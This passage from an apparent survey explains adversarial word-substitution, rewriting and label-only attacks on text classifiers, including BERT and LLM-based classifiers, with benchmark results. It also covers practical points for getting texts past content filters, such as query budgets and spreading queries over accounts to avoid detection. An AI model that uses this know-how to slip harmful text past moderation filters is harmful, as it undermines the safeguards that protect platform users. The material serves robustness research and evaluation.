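If none of the five had flipped the label, TextFooler would have kept the one that lowered the probability of "positive" most, provided any of them lowered it, and moved on to "actor". This is a greedy search: it takes the best available step each time and never goes back. For a text of n words in which the attack tries to replace m, it makes at most 1 + n + 50m queries. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries for short film reviews of about 20 words. They used about 21 of these to rank the words and the other 145 or so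 to test replacements.

The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on those reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On long film reviews from IMDB, it changed only 6.1% of the words, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. Older models did even worse, with a word-level LSTM falling from 89.8% to 0.3% on the long reviews. Fake news was the hardest of the five classification tasks to attack, and BERT still labelled 19.3% of the articles correctly. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model label real news as fake but much harder to make it label fake news as real.

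Removing parts of TextFooler showed what each contributed. When the attack chose words at random but changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy on AG's News fell only to 80.8%, compared with 12.5% for the full attack. Without the sentence-similarity check, accuracy on the short reviews fell to 6.2% rather than 11.5%, but the replacements were worse. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the check and with "diction" when it didn't.

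### Genetic search, weighted synonyms and masked language models

A greedy search can get stuck with a replacement that looks best at first but combines badly with later ones. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* by using a genetic algorithm, which works on many altered texts at once. Their attack starts with 60 copies of the text and changes one word in each. It picks the word at random, finds up to eight neighbours in the same kind of adjusted embedding space, keeps the four that fit best according to a language model, and chooses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

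The attack then draws pairs of parents from the copies, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier, and builds a child from each pair by taking each word from one parent or the other at random. If one parent has "horrific acting, terrible plot" and the other has "terrible acting, horrific plot", their child could have both changes. Each child then gets one more word replacement. The attack always keeps the best text for the next round, and it gives up after 20 rounds. An attack that runs all 20 rounds takes 4,800 queries, because it tests four candidates for each of 60 texts in every round.

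Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to replace words in IMDB reviews cut to 100 words. It fooled an LSTM on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Greedily applying the same word replacement without the genetic algorithm succeeded on 52%. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) also evolves texts, aiming for both a wrong label and a close resemblance to the original.

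Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, kept the greedy search but changed the order in which it replaces words. Their attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, and picks the name that appears most often in texts with other labels. For every word wᵢ it finds the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and calls that fall ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency Sᵢ, the fall when the unknown token takes the word's place, which is the same as DeepWordBug's replace-1 score. Then it ranks the words by

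Hᵢ = [exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)] × ΔPᵢ.

Suppose "dreadful" has a saliency of 0.60, but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.05, while "plot" has a saliency of 0.10 and a synonym that lowers it by 0.20. Ranking by saliency alone would put "dreadful" first. PWWS multiplies the drop in probability, ΔP, by the exponential of the saliency. The score for "dreadful" is then exp(0.60 − 0.10) × 0.05/0.20 ≈ 1.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41 times the score for "plot", so "plot" goes first. A word can strongly affect the classifier and still be a poor target if its synonyms affect the classifier in much the same way. Saliencies usually lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential can favour one word over another by a factor of at most about 2.7, and ΔP often decides the order.

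On IMDB, PWWS lowered the accuracy of a word-level CNN from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone, with the same synonyms, lowered it to 9.6% but replaced 14.4% of the words. PWWS was less effective on news topics, where the same type of model still labelled 56.7% of AG's News items correctly. Even a few replacements can still change what a text means. In one negative review, PWWS fooled the classifier with one replacement, which changed the reviewer's score from "1/10" to "7".

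TextFooler and PWWS both look up replacements for a word without considering the sentence around it. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead gets its candidates from BERT, a masked language model, which has learned to fill in hidden words from their context. The attack uses one copy of BERT to fool another that was trained further as a classifier. It ranks the words in a sentence by masking each in turn and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. It then runs the whole sentence through the attacking copy and takes the top predictions at each position as candidates.

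The attack leaves the words visible at this stage so that BERT's predictions tend to stay closer to the original meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily predict "dog". One pass through the model yields candidates for every position. BERT splits rare words into subword tokens, so for these words the attack combines predictions for the pieces and keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most natural.

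A replacement word that fits the context may still mean the opposite of the original, since "good" and "bad" fit in most of the same sentences. BERT-Attack removes known antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers, but Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it still sometimes uses antonyms or unrelated words. In one successful attack, the classifier no longer labelled a review positive after "i highly recommend it" was changed to "i inordinately recommend it".

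### Comparing like with like

Li, Ma and colleagues ran three of these attacks against BERT classifiers. Before the attacks, the classifiers correctly labelled 95.6% of Yelp reviews and 94.2% of AG's News items.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
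| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG's News | Genetic | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

On Yelp, the attack success rates are about 95% for BERT-Attack and 93% for TextFooler, so BERT-Attack's main gain is that it changes a third as many words and needs far fewer queries. The genetic attack's weaker results may not be due to its search method, because the attacks also differ in their replacements and constraints. As published, the genetic attack considers at most eight neighbours for each word, while TextFooler considers up to 50, so a better search could still do worse because it has fewer words to choose from.

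Yoo and colleagues separated these effects by giving every search method the same replacements and constraints. The table shows their results against BERT on Yelp, first with replacements from the adjusted embeddings and then with WordNet synonyms. "Full greedy" tests every replacement of every remaining word at each step. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best texts after each step instead of one. Particle swarm optimisation is related to genetic search, but it also copies words into each text from the best texts found so far.

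| Search method | Success, embeddings | Queries | Success, WordNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranking by deletion (TextFooler) | 33.7% | 189 | 54.3% | 238 |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 259 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam search | 42.7% | 5,546 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

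When both methods choose from the same replacement words, genetic search succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler's method but uses 27 to 35 times as many queries. Full greedy search does a little better than genetic search on this data and uses far fewer queries, which casts some doubt on the benefit of breeding. Alzantot and colleagues easily beat a greedy baseline, but that baseline chose which words to replace at random, whereas full greedy search compares all of them.

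The choice of search matters less than the choice of replacements. In the embedding columns, the best search succeeds 17 percentage points more often than the worst. When Yoo and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but took replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units, the success rate rose from 33.7% to 91.9%. Constraints on the replacements also matter. TextFooler's own paper implies a 93% success rate on Yelp with the same kind of embeddings and the same ranking method, and the stricter similarity checks that Yoo and colleagues applied probably explain most of the drop to 33.7%. A high success rate may therefore depend as much on which changes the attacker was allowed to make as on the model.

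Changing words in random order also works surprisingly well in this table, although it made TextFooler much less effective in the test by Jin and colleagues. That test fixed the share of words the attack could change. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words, so a bad order mostly led to more changes. A test of BERT-Attack on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, fits this explanation. Attacking the most important words first reduced accuracy to 7.9% and changed 8.8% of the words. Starting with the least important still reduced accuracy to 27.2%, but changed 15.0% of the words.

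Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of queries ranking needs, while full greedy and beam search need about four times as many. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking when texts are long or queries are limited, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

### Rewriting whole sentences

All these attacks preserve the sentence's structure. Other attacks change the wording more freely, and they differ in what they need from the target model.

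Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for general paraphrase rules, which they called semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). According to Jin and colleagues, the method derives these rules from paraphrases produced by machine-translating text into another language and back. A rule might change "what is" to "what's" wherever it occurs. To test a rule, the attacker has to query the target on many texts and see how often its answer changes. The attacker can then apply a rule that works to new texts without any search. In a human evaluation, adversarial texts made with the rules scored higher for quality than texts that people had written.

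Paraphrasing text without feedback from the target classifier reduces its accuracy only modestly. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) translated IMDB reviews into German and back, which reduced a word-level CNN's accuracy by 25% in relative terms. They then built a generator that learns from the target's responses. It is an encoder-decoder, a network that takes in one text and produces another, and it can output both whole words and individual letters. They first trained it on five million pairs of paraphrases with some added misspellings. For example, a pair might match "movie was good" with "film is gud".

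The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the generator tries out texts and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward was

r = R_A + 0.5 × R_S + 0.25 × R_L,

where R_A is 1 minus the target's probability for the correct label, R_S measures similarity of meaning, and R_L measures similarity of spelling. The generator writes two versions of each text, one by sampling from its probabilities and one by always taking the likeliest next word or letter. Suppose the sampled version leaves the correct label a probability of 0.2 and scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.8 for spelling. Its reward is 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1.45. If the other version earns 1.00, the sampled one did better by 0.45, and training makes texts like it more likely.

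| Attack | Relative loss of accuracy, IMDB (word-level CNN) | Relative loss of accuracy, AG's News (character-level CNN) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into German and back | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 33.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 68.7% | 65.8% |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | 79.4% | 72.2% |

Learning from the target's probabilities thus roughly doubled the damage. But the attacker also needed labelled texts for training, which Vijayaraghavan and Roy took from the same datasets as the target's training texts, using different examples. This makes the attack closer to gray-box than black-box under NIST's definitions.

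*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to single words instead of whole sentences. It starts with BERT and trains about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters to propose replacements that lower the target's confidence in the correct label. The trained model then supplies candidates for a familiar search, which ranks words by the effect of deleting them and replaces them greedily. Against BERT classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text, not counting the queries used for training. Chen and colleagues consider the training queries cheap because they ran the target themselves, but those queries might be expensive for an attacker who pays a company for each one. The learned replacements aren't necessarily synonyms. In one example, replacing the full stop after "people"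 with a "g" to make "peopleg" was enough to change the classifier's prediction.

Attackers can now skip this training and ask a large language model to do the rewriting. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system, TREPAT, which searches among a language model's rewrites but needs the target's scores. The paper's own attack receives only labels and is limited to ten queries per text. One copy of a language model rewrites a claim, and automatic checks test whether the rewrite reads well and still asserts the same thing. If the rewrite fails a check or doesn't fool the target, a second copy uses the results to revise the instructions for the next attempt.

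The attack targeted four fact-checking systems, which look up evidence for a claim and then judge whether it is true. It fooled the modern ones, all built on large language models, on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims. Without the second copy, the range was 14.55% to 35.92%, so most of the success came from rewriting alone. Revising the instructions helped most against the systems that were hardest to fool, adding about ten percentage points on one of them.

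On the same modern systems, word-level and letter-level attacks such as TextFooler and DeepWordBug succeeded at most 3.90% of the time. The comparison favours rewriting, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge, because the older attacks need probabilities that these targets don't reveal. The researchers could therefore only run them as transfer attacks. TextFooler's texts transfer poorly even between simpler classifiers. When Jin and colleagues gave an LSTM the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, it labelled 85.1% of them correctly.

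These results do not show that today's language models are more robust classifiers than BERT was in 2019, either. A success rate of 20% to 40% is well below TextFooler's 93% on Yelp, but TextFooler could read probabilities and used hundreds of queries per text. The fact-checking systems can also fail before the language model reaches a verdict. The attack succeeded on 97.02% of the claims against the fourth system, an older one that finds evidence by matching words. A rewrite that avoids the words in the stored evidence can leave such a system with nothing relevant to judge.

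## How can an attack work when the model returns only a label?

TextFooler and similar attacks choose which words to replace by measuring drops in the model's output probability, but an attacker who receives only the label can't do that. Most single edits leave the label unchanged, so an edit that nearly worked looks the same as one that did nothing. If one edit in 20 flips the label, each reply carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, less than a third of the one bit from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

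Label-only attacks usually start from a text that the model already gets wrong. Close to the boundary between two labels, a single edit can flip the label, so the attacker learns more from each reply. Brendel and colleagues did this with images, starting from a picture the model mislabelled and moving it step by step toward the original. With text, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises Sim(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x), where Sim is an automatic similarity score that the attacker can compute without querying the target.

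The attacker usually replaces words at random until the label is wrong, then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, and finally swaps the remaining replacements for closer synonyms.

### A ten-word example

Suppose a classifier labels "A warm and funny film with a truly wonderful cast" positive. (The example and its labels are invented.)

| Query | Text sent | Label |
|---|---|---|
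| 1 | A warm and funny film … | positive |
| 2 | A warm and funny picture … | positive |
| 3 | A tepid and funny picture … | positive |
| 4 | A tepid and farcical picture … | negative |
| 5 | A tepid and farcical film … | negative |
| 6 | A warm and farcical picture … | negative |
| 7 | A warm and farcical film … | positive |
| 8–17 | A warm and farcical …, with ten other synonyms of "film" | negative for four |
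| 18–32 | A warm and … movie, with 15 other synonyms of "funny" | negative for six |

The first stage ends at query 4. In queries 5 and 6, the attacker restores "film" and "warm" separately, and the label stays negative both times. (Restoring "funny" would only recreate the text of query 3.) The attacker keeps "warm" restored because that brings the text closer to the original. Restoring "film" as well makes the label positive again, so the attacker leaves "picture" in place for now.

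In the third stage, four synonyms of "film" keep the label negative, and the closest is "movie". Six synonyms of "funny" also keep it negative, and the closest is "comical". The attack ends with "A warm and comical movie with a truly wonderful cast" after 32 queries, 25 of them in the third stage.

### From genetic search to HQA-Attack

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) set out these three stages for text in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. They said they were the first to explore the label-only setting in language processing, but Saxena (2020) had posted such an attack in *TextDecepter* four months earlier, and Lowd and Meek's spammer had used only labels in 2005.

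Their attack starts by replacing at most 30% of the words. Its third stage is a genetic algorithm like the one Alzantot and colleagues used, but it selects texts for similarity to the original, since the model already mislabels every text it keeps. On IMDB reviews, the full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1% by changing 3.1% of the words. TextFooler cut it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%.

The genetic attack does better than TextFooler with less information, probably because it keeps improving its text after the label flips, while TextFooler stops there. TextFooler also rejects replacements that fail a similarity check, and the genetic attack sets no such minimum. Maheshwary and colleagues don't report how many queries they used. Their rules allow 25 rounds of changes for each replaced word and up to 50 synonyms per round, so three replaced words could take 3,750 queries.

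Most of the improvement comes from restoring original words. On IMDB, the starting texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words. Restoring words without the genetic algorithm reduced this to 6.0%, and adding the algorithm brought it to 3.1%.

Later attacks were designed to make better use of each query. TextHoaxer represents all the word replacements as a table of shifts in embedding space and adjusts the whole table, favouring small shifts and few changed words. LeapAttack moves the text close to the decision boundary, uses random trials to estimate which direction to take, and converts that direction back into words. *TextHacker* (2022) estimates how much each word matters from the labels returned by earlier queries.

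*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changed the second and third stages. Earlier attacks ranked the words once per round to decide which to restore, but each restoration changes how much the next one would help. HQA-Attack therefore ranks them again after every restoration. Restoring n words this way takes up to n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 1,830 for 60 words.

In the third stage, HQA-Attack avoids testing every synonym. It tries five at random and keeps the closest one that leaves the label wrong. It then takes five neighbours of that word and computes, without any queries, how much each would raise or lower the similarity to the original. Call the kept word's vector v, a neighbour's vector vⱼ, and the resulting change in similarity dⱼ. The attack estimates the best direction as

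u = Σⱼ (dⱼ / Σₖ |dₖ|) × (vⱼ − v).

If there were only two neighbours, and one raised the similarity by 0.03 while the other lowered it by 0.01, their weights would be 0.75 and −0.25. The attack moves toward the first and away from the second. It then looks in that direction for a synonym of the original word that keeps the label wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared four attacks on BERT with 1,000 queries per text:

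| Attack | Similarity, AG's News | Words changed | Similarity, Yelp | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 60.5% | 17.8% | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 63.2% | 15.8% | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| LeapAttack | 62.6% | 16.1% | 72.7% | 9.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 73.8% | 11.0% | 81.9% | 6.8% |

The attacks share the same random start, so they fool the classifier on the same texts, leaving it with 2.8% accuracy on AG's News and 0.6% on Yelp. They differ only in how close their altered texts are to the originals.

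The ranking may not be reliable. On IMDB with a limit of 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues report a similarity of 89.2% for HQA-Attack and 84.7% for TextHoaxer. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the same two attacks on BERT with the same dataset and limit, and found TextHoaxer ahead, at 94.5% to 92.9%.

### PivotAttack: starting from the original text

A random start can damage a text so badly that the attacker uses most of the allowed queries repairing it. *LimeAttack* (2023) avoided this by starting from the unaltered text and estimating which words mattered. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the unaltered text, but looks for groups of words instead of scoring each word separately.

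A pivot set is a group of words in the input that, if kept in place, usually preserves the model's label even when many of the other words are removed. To test a set S, the attack keeps its words, hides others at random and asks the model for a label. The set's score, p(S), is the probability that the label stays the same. Hiding several words at once changes the label more often than a single edit does, so an attacker who sees only labels can learn from the changes.

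The attack adds one word at a time until the score reaches 0.85. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the best single word was "great", but its score was too low. Adding "character" raised the score past the threshold.

Choosing between sets resembles a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each set is a machine, and each query is one pull. PivotAttack uses a standard method for this problem, KL-LUCB, which spends its pulls on the sets whose ranking is still in doubt. The method guarantees that

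P(p(S) ≥ p(S*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is the chosen set and S* the best one. In the experiments, ε was 0.9 and δ was 0.85. The guarantee is then that the chosen set scores within 0.9 of the best with a probability of at least 15%. Since scores run from 0 to 1, that guarantees almost nothing, and the method has to justify itself by its results.

Finding the pivot set may use up to 80% of the queries. The attack then replaces its words with near-synonyms, preferring those that keep the sentence most similar, and skips any version that changes too many words. Liang and colleagues tested it with 100 queries per text on eight target models: two older word-level networks, BERT and two smaller relatives, Gemma 3, and two versions of Qwen2.5. These are the results for BERT:

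| Dataset | PivotAttack success | Words changed | Best of seven other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 47.5% | 5.9% | 41.3% |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 39.7% | 1.9% | 39.0% |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 30.6% | 6.4% | 27.2% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 15.5% | 2.2% | 16.3% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 9.7% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

PivotAttack is ahead on three datasets, level on one and behind on one. Yelp reviews average 133 words, so 100 queries is less than one per word. Liang and colleagues report text similarity only for BERT on Yelp, where PivotAttack scored 99.5% and its rivals 99.3% or 99.4%. Such high scores are unsurprising when an attack changes so few words.

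Choosing the pivot words carefully helps somewhat. Against the word-level LSTM, choosing them at random lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

### LBA: deciding which texts are worth a query

LBA keeps the random start but changes how the attacker then improves the text. Earlier attacks choose replacements one word at a time and may never revisit them, whereas LBA repeatedly picks a replaced word at random and proposes a different synonym. Before querying the model, it scores the proposal by multiplying two numbers. One reflects how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong label so far, and the other combines similarity, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency.

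It then decides whether to accept the proposed text x′ in place of the current text x*, using a rule from a sampling method called Metropolis-Hastings:

α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) × g(x′ | x*)]).

Here π is the combined score, and the g terms adjust for how likely the search is to move in each direction. If the g terms are equal, and the new text scores 0.2 and the current text scores 0.4, then α is 0.5. The attack compares α with a random number, so it occasionally accepts a worse text, which may lead to a better one later. It queries the target only about the new texts it accepts.

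Guo and colleagues tested six target models on 500 texts from each dataset, with three budgets per dataset. The table shows results for the transformer models at the smallest budget.

| Target | Dataset | Queries | Success | Similarity | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MR | 50 | 90.7% | 0.85 | 14.0% |
| BERT | AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 0.85 | 14.3% |
| BERT | Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 0.93 | 8.2% |
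| BERT | IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 0.97 | 4.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | MR | 50 | 89.6% | 0.83 | 14.9% |
| LLaMA 2 | Yelp | 200 | 63.1% | 0.88 | 12.9% |
| Vicuna | MR | 50 | 96.6% | 0.87 | 11.4% |
| Vicuna | Yelp | 200 | 74.7% | 0.91 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | MR | 50 | 71.7% | 0.79 | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | Yelp | 200 | 50.7% | 0.77 | 22.3% |

The success rates come from the random start that the attacks share. LBA's contribution is to keep the text more similar to the original. On Yelp with BERT, the next-best label-only attack reached a similarity of 0.86 and changed 17.2% of the words. GPT-4o was the hardest of these models to fool and needed the most changes. Texts with high similarity scores can still contain strange replacements, such as "top buttocks" for "top notch" in a description of a restaurant's service that fooled LLaMA 2.

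With few queries, the random start can beat a score-based attack. TextFooler, which is score-based, succeeded on only 13.7% of MR reviews with 50 queries, because ranking the words took about 21 queries. With 150 queries, it succeeded on 73.2%.

The gap between LBA's 90.7% and PivotAttack's 47.5% on MR mostly reflects different test rules rather than a difference in strength. Both papers tested Maheshwary and colleagues' genetic attack against BERT on MR with 100 queries. Liang and colleagues, who limit the share of changed words, report 36.6% success with 5.3% of the words changed. Guo and colleagues report 93.6% success with 27.2% changed.

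### OASIS: running several attacks in a row

Different attacks fail on different texts, so an attacker can try a second one where the first fails. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, looked for the best sequence of three attacks from a pool of seven. They searched using BERT and 100 texts from MR, and chose a compromise between a high success rate and few changed words. The chosen sequence was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard (which uses a separate model to find important words), then TextHacker. They used it unchanged on the other models and datasets.

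The attack searched with a genetic algorithm because, according to the paper, testing every sequence would be impractical. But there are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences, and the algorithm ran for ten generations with 30 sequences in each, so testing them all might have taken no more work.

The attacks in the sequence share a limit of 1,000 queries, and each starts again from the original text with the queries that remain. OASIS accepts a text only if at most 10% of the words have changed and its similarity to the original is at least 0.9. The paper reports no similarity scores other than that threshold.

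| Target | SST-2 | AG's News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level CNN | 52.3% | 60.3% | 79.8% | 85.2% |
| Word-level LSTM | 38.7% | 42.5% | 66.1% | 89.3% |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% | 36.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 48.7% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0% | 41.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |

These are the highest success rates in the paper's comparison, but often by a small margin. On Yahoo with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, HQA-Attack alone reached 55.8%, 0.7 points less than the whole sequence. Another sequence that began with HQA-Attack reached only 49.5%, which is hard to explain if the later attacks only deal with texts the first one missed. This suggests caution about differences of a few points.

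### Zero-shot and fine-tuned targets

A zero-shot model classifies texts from instructions alone, while a fine-tuned model has had further training on labelled examples. PivotAttack and OASIS report different results on which is easier to fool. The table shows success rates against Qwen2.5 on the three datasets both papers used.

| Dataset | PivotAttack, zero-shot | PivotAttack, fine-tuned | OASIS, zero-shot | OASIS, fine-tuned |
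|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.6% | 29.6% | 48.7% | 42.0% |
| Yahoo | 93.5% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Yelp | 16.1% | 3.9% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

The 93.5% on Yahoo is less impressive than it looks, because the zero-shot model labelled only 23.7% of those questions correctly before any attack. But PivotAttack also found the fine-tuned model harder to attack on Yelp, where both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models were accurate beforehand.

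In the OASIS paper's tests of single attacks, LimeAttack and VIWHard, which first pick out important words, did better against the zero-shot model on all four datasets. HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer, which start from a heavily altered text, did better against the fine-tuned one. On Yelp, HQA-Attack's success rose from 16.1% against the zero-shot model to 61.3% against the fine-tuned one, while LimeAttack's fell from 38.3% to 16.2%. How an attack starts may help explain which model is easier to fool, but it can't be the whole explanation, since even TextHoaxer did better against the zero-shot model under PivotAttack's limit of 100 queries. Fine-tuning may protect a model from an attacker with few queries but leave it vulnerable to one with more. PivotAttack's experiments used a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger models.

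### Is a label-only attack the realistic one?

Some public services hide their probabilities and others return them, though papers on label-only attacks usually call the setting realistic on the grounds that most services hide them. The fact-checking systems that Bethany and colleagues attacked did hide theirs. Perspective returned a score, and so did Google Cloud's service, which Li and colleagues attacked using its scores before Liu and colleagues chose it as one of two services for testing HQA-Attack.

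The number of queries is a more general constraint. Because Google and Alibaba limited use of their services, Liu and colleagues attacked only 100 short reviews, with at most 350 queries each. HQA-Attack reached similarities of 81.8% and 83.4%, compared with 76.1% and 78.3% for TextHoaxer. Even this small test allowed each attack method up to 35,000 requests per service. Guo and colleagues based their budgets on TextFooler's average number of queries, not on any service's limits.

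At one request per second, 350 queries take about six minutes, a minor inconvenience for someone trying to get a single review past a filter. A spammer with 10,000 different messages would need up to 3.5 million requests. Reusing one successful message would take fewer requests, but it would be easier to block. An attacker can avoid querying the target by building the texts against another model, but those texts often fail to fool the target. When Maheshwary and colleagues gave an LSTM the IMDB reviews they had altered to fool BERT, the LSTM still labelled 86.9% of them correctly.

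An attacker also has to send many nearly identical texts. In the ten-word example, all 32 queries share at least seven words with the original, so a service could spot them by counting the words an account's messages have in common. Guo and colleagues warn that similar queries may expose an attacker, but none of the three 2026 papers tests an attack on a service that looks for them. Spreading the queries over many accounts would make them harder to spot, at some extra cost.

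The papers also count every query equally, although some are riskier than others. If "positive" had meant "blocked" in the ten-word example, the filter would have blocked 19 of the 32 messages, which might have got the account suspended. Starting from the original text, as PivotAttack does, probably gets more early messages blocked than starting from a text the filter already lets through.

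## Does the altered text still mean the same to people?

A film review called its subject "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", and a BERT classifier labelled it negative. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, changed "hardly" to "just", and the classifier then rated the review positive with 99.8% confidence. This counts as a successful attack, but "just memorable" is more favourable than "hardly memorable", so the positive label may be correct.

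Morris and colleagues give this example and others from the same attack. "A riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The new adjectives turn the praise into a complaint, and "motorbike" makes the phrase nonsense. In a lukewarm review, "some clever bits" became "some clever smithereens". Nobody would write that, but a reader could still tell that the review was lukewarm.

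A bad replacement can change a text's meaning without changing the label people give it. Some studies ask people to label the altered text, and others ask whether it means the same as the original. Altered texts do much worse on the second question.

### Where the bad replacements come from

Opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so ordinary embeddings can place them close together. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart.

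In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the candidates that such methods supply. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News items, collected the top 30 candidates for each from three sources, and looked up the candidates in WordNet. The table shows the average number of each kind of candidate.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Anything else |
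|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The adjustment removed the antonyms, but few of the remaining candidates were synonyms. Some words in the last column may still be usable, since WordNet doesn't list every word that fits a sentence, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate these words.

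PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the text uses. "Recommend" can mean to praise something or to urge someone to do something, so "I highly recommend it" can become "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news items. About 20% of the replacements matched the original sense and 75% belonged to a different one. The sense of each original word was assigned by a program, so some of these classifications are probably wrong.

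### Why automatic checks let them through

An attack can reject bad replacements by setting a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one. Chiang and Lee tested how well similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the adjusted embeddings, the score was 0.980 for antonyms but only 0.627 for synonyms in the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word it was 0.433, so a higher threshold tends to favour swaps like "recommends" for "recommend".

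Checks on whole sentences were no better at detecting a reversed meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news item and compared the results using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words usually left the similarity above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their acceptance threshold at 0.85 or lower. The encoder gives two sentences a high similarity score when they share most of their words, even if the remaining words change the meaning.

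*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found that TextFooler also weakens its sentence check by comparing each new version with the previous version, so the text can drift from the original. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.878, which allows an angle of about 29° between the two sentence vectors. Two steps in the same direction could leave the text about 57° from the original, a similarity of only 0.54. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Removing the check altogether had raised the original rates by only a few points.

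Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, had found no mistakes, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to incorrect forms. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

### What people made of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. They used 100 altered texts for each combination of attack and dataset. For each text, ten workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

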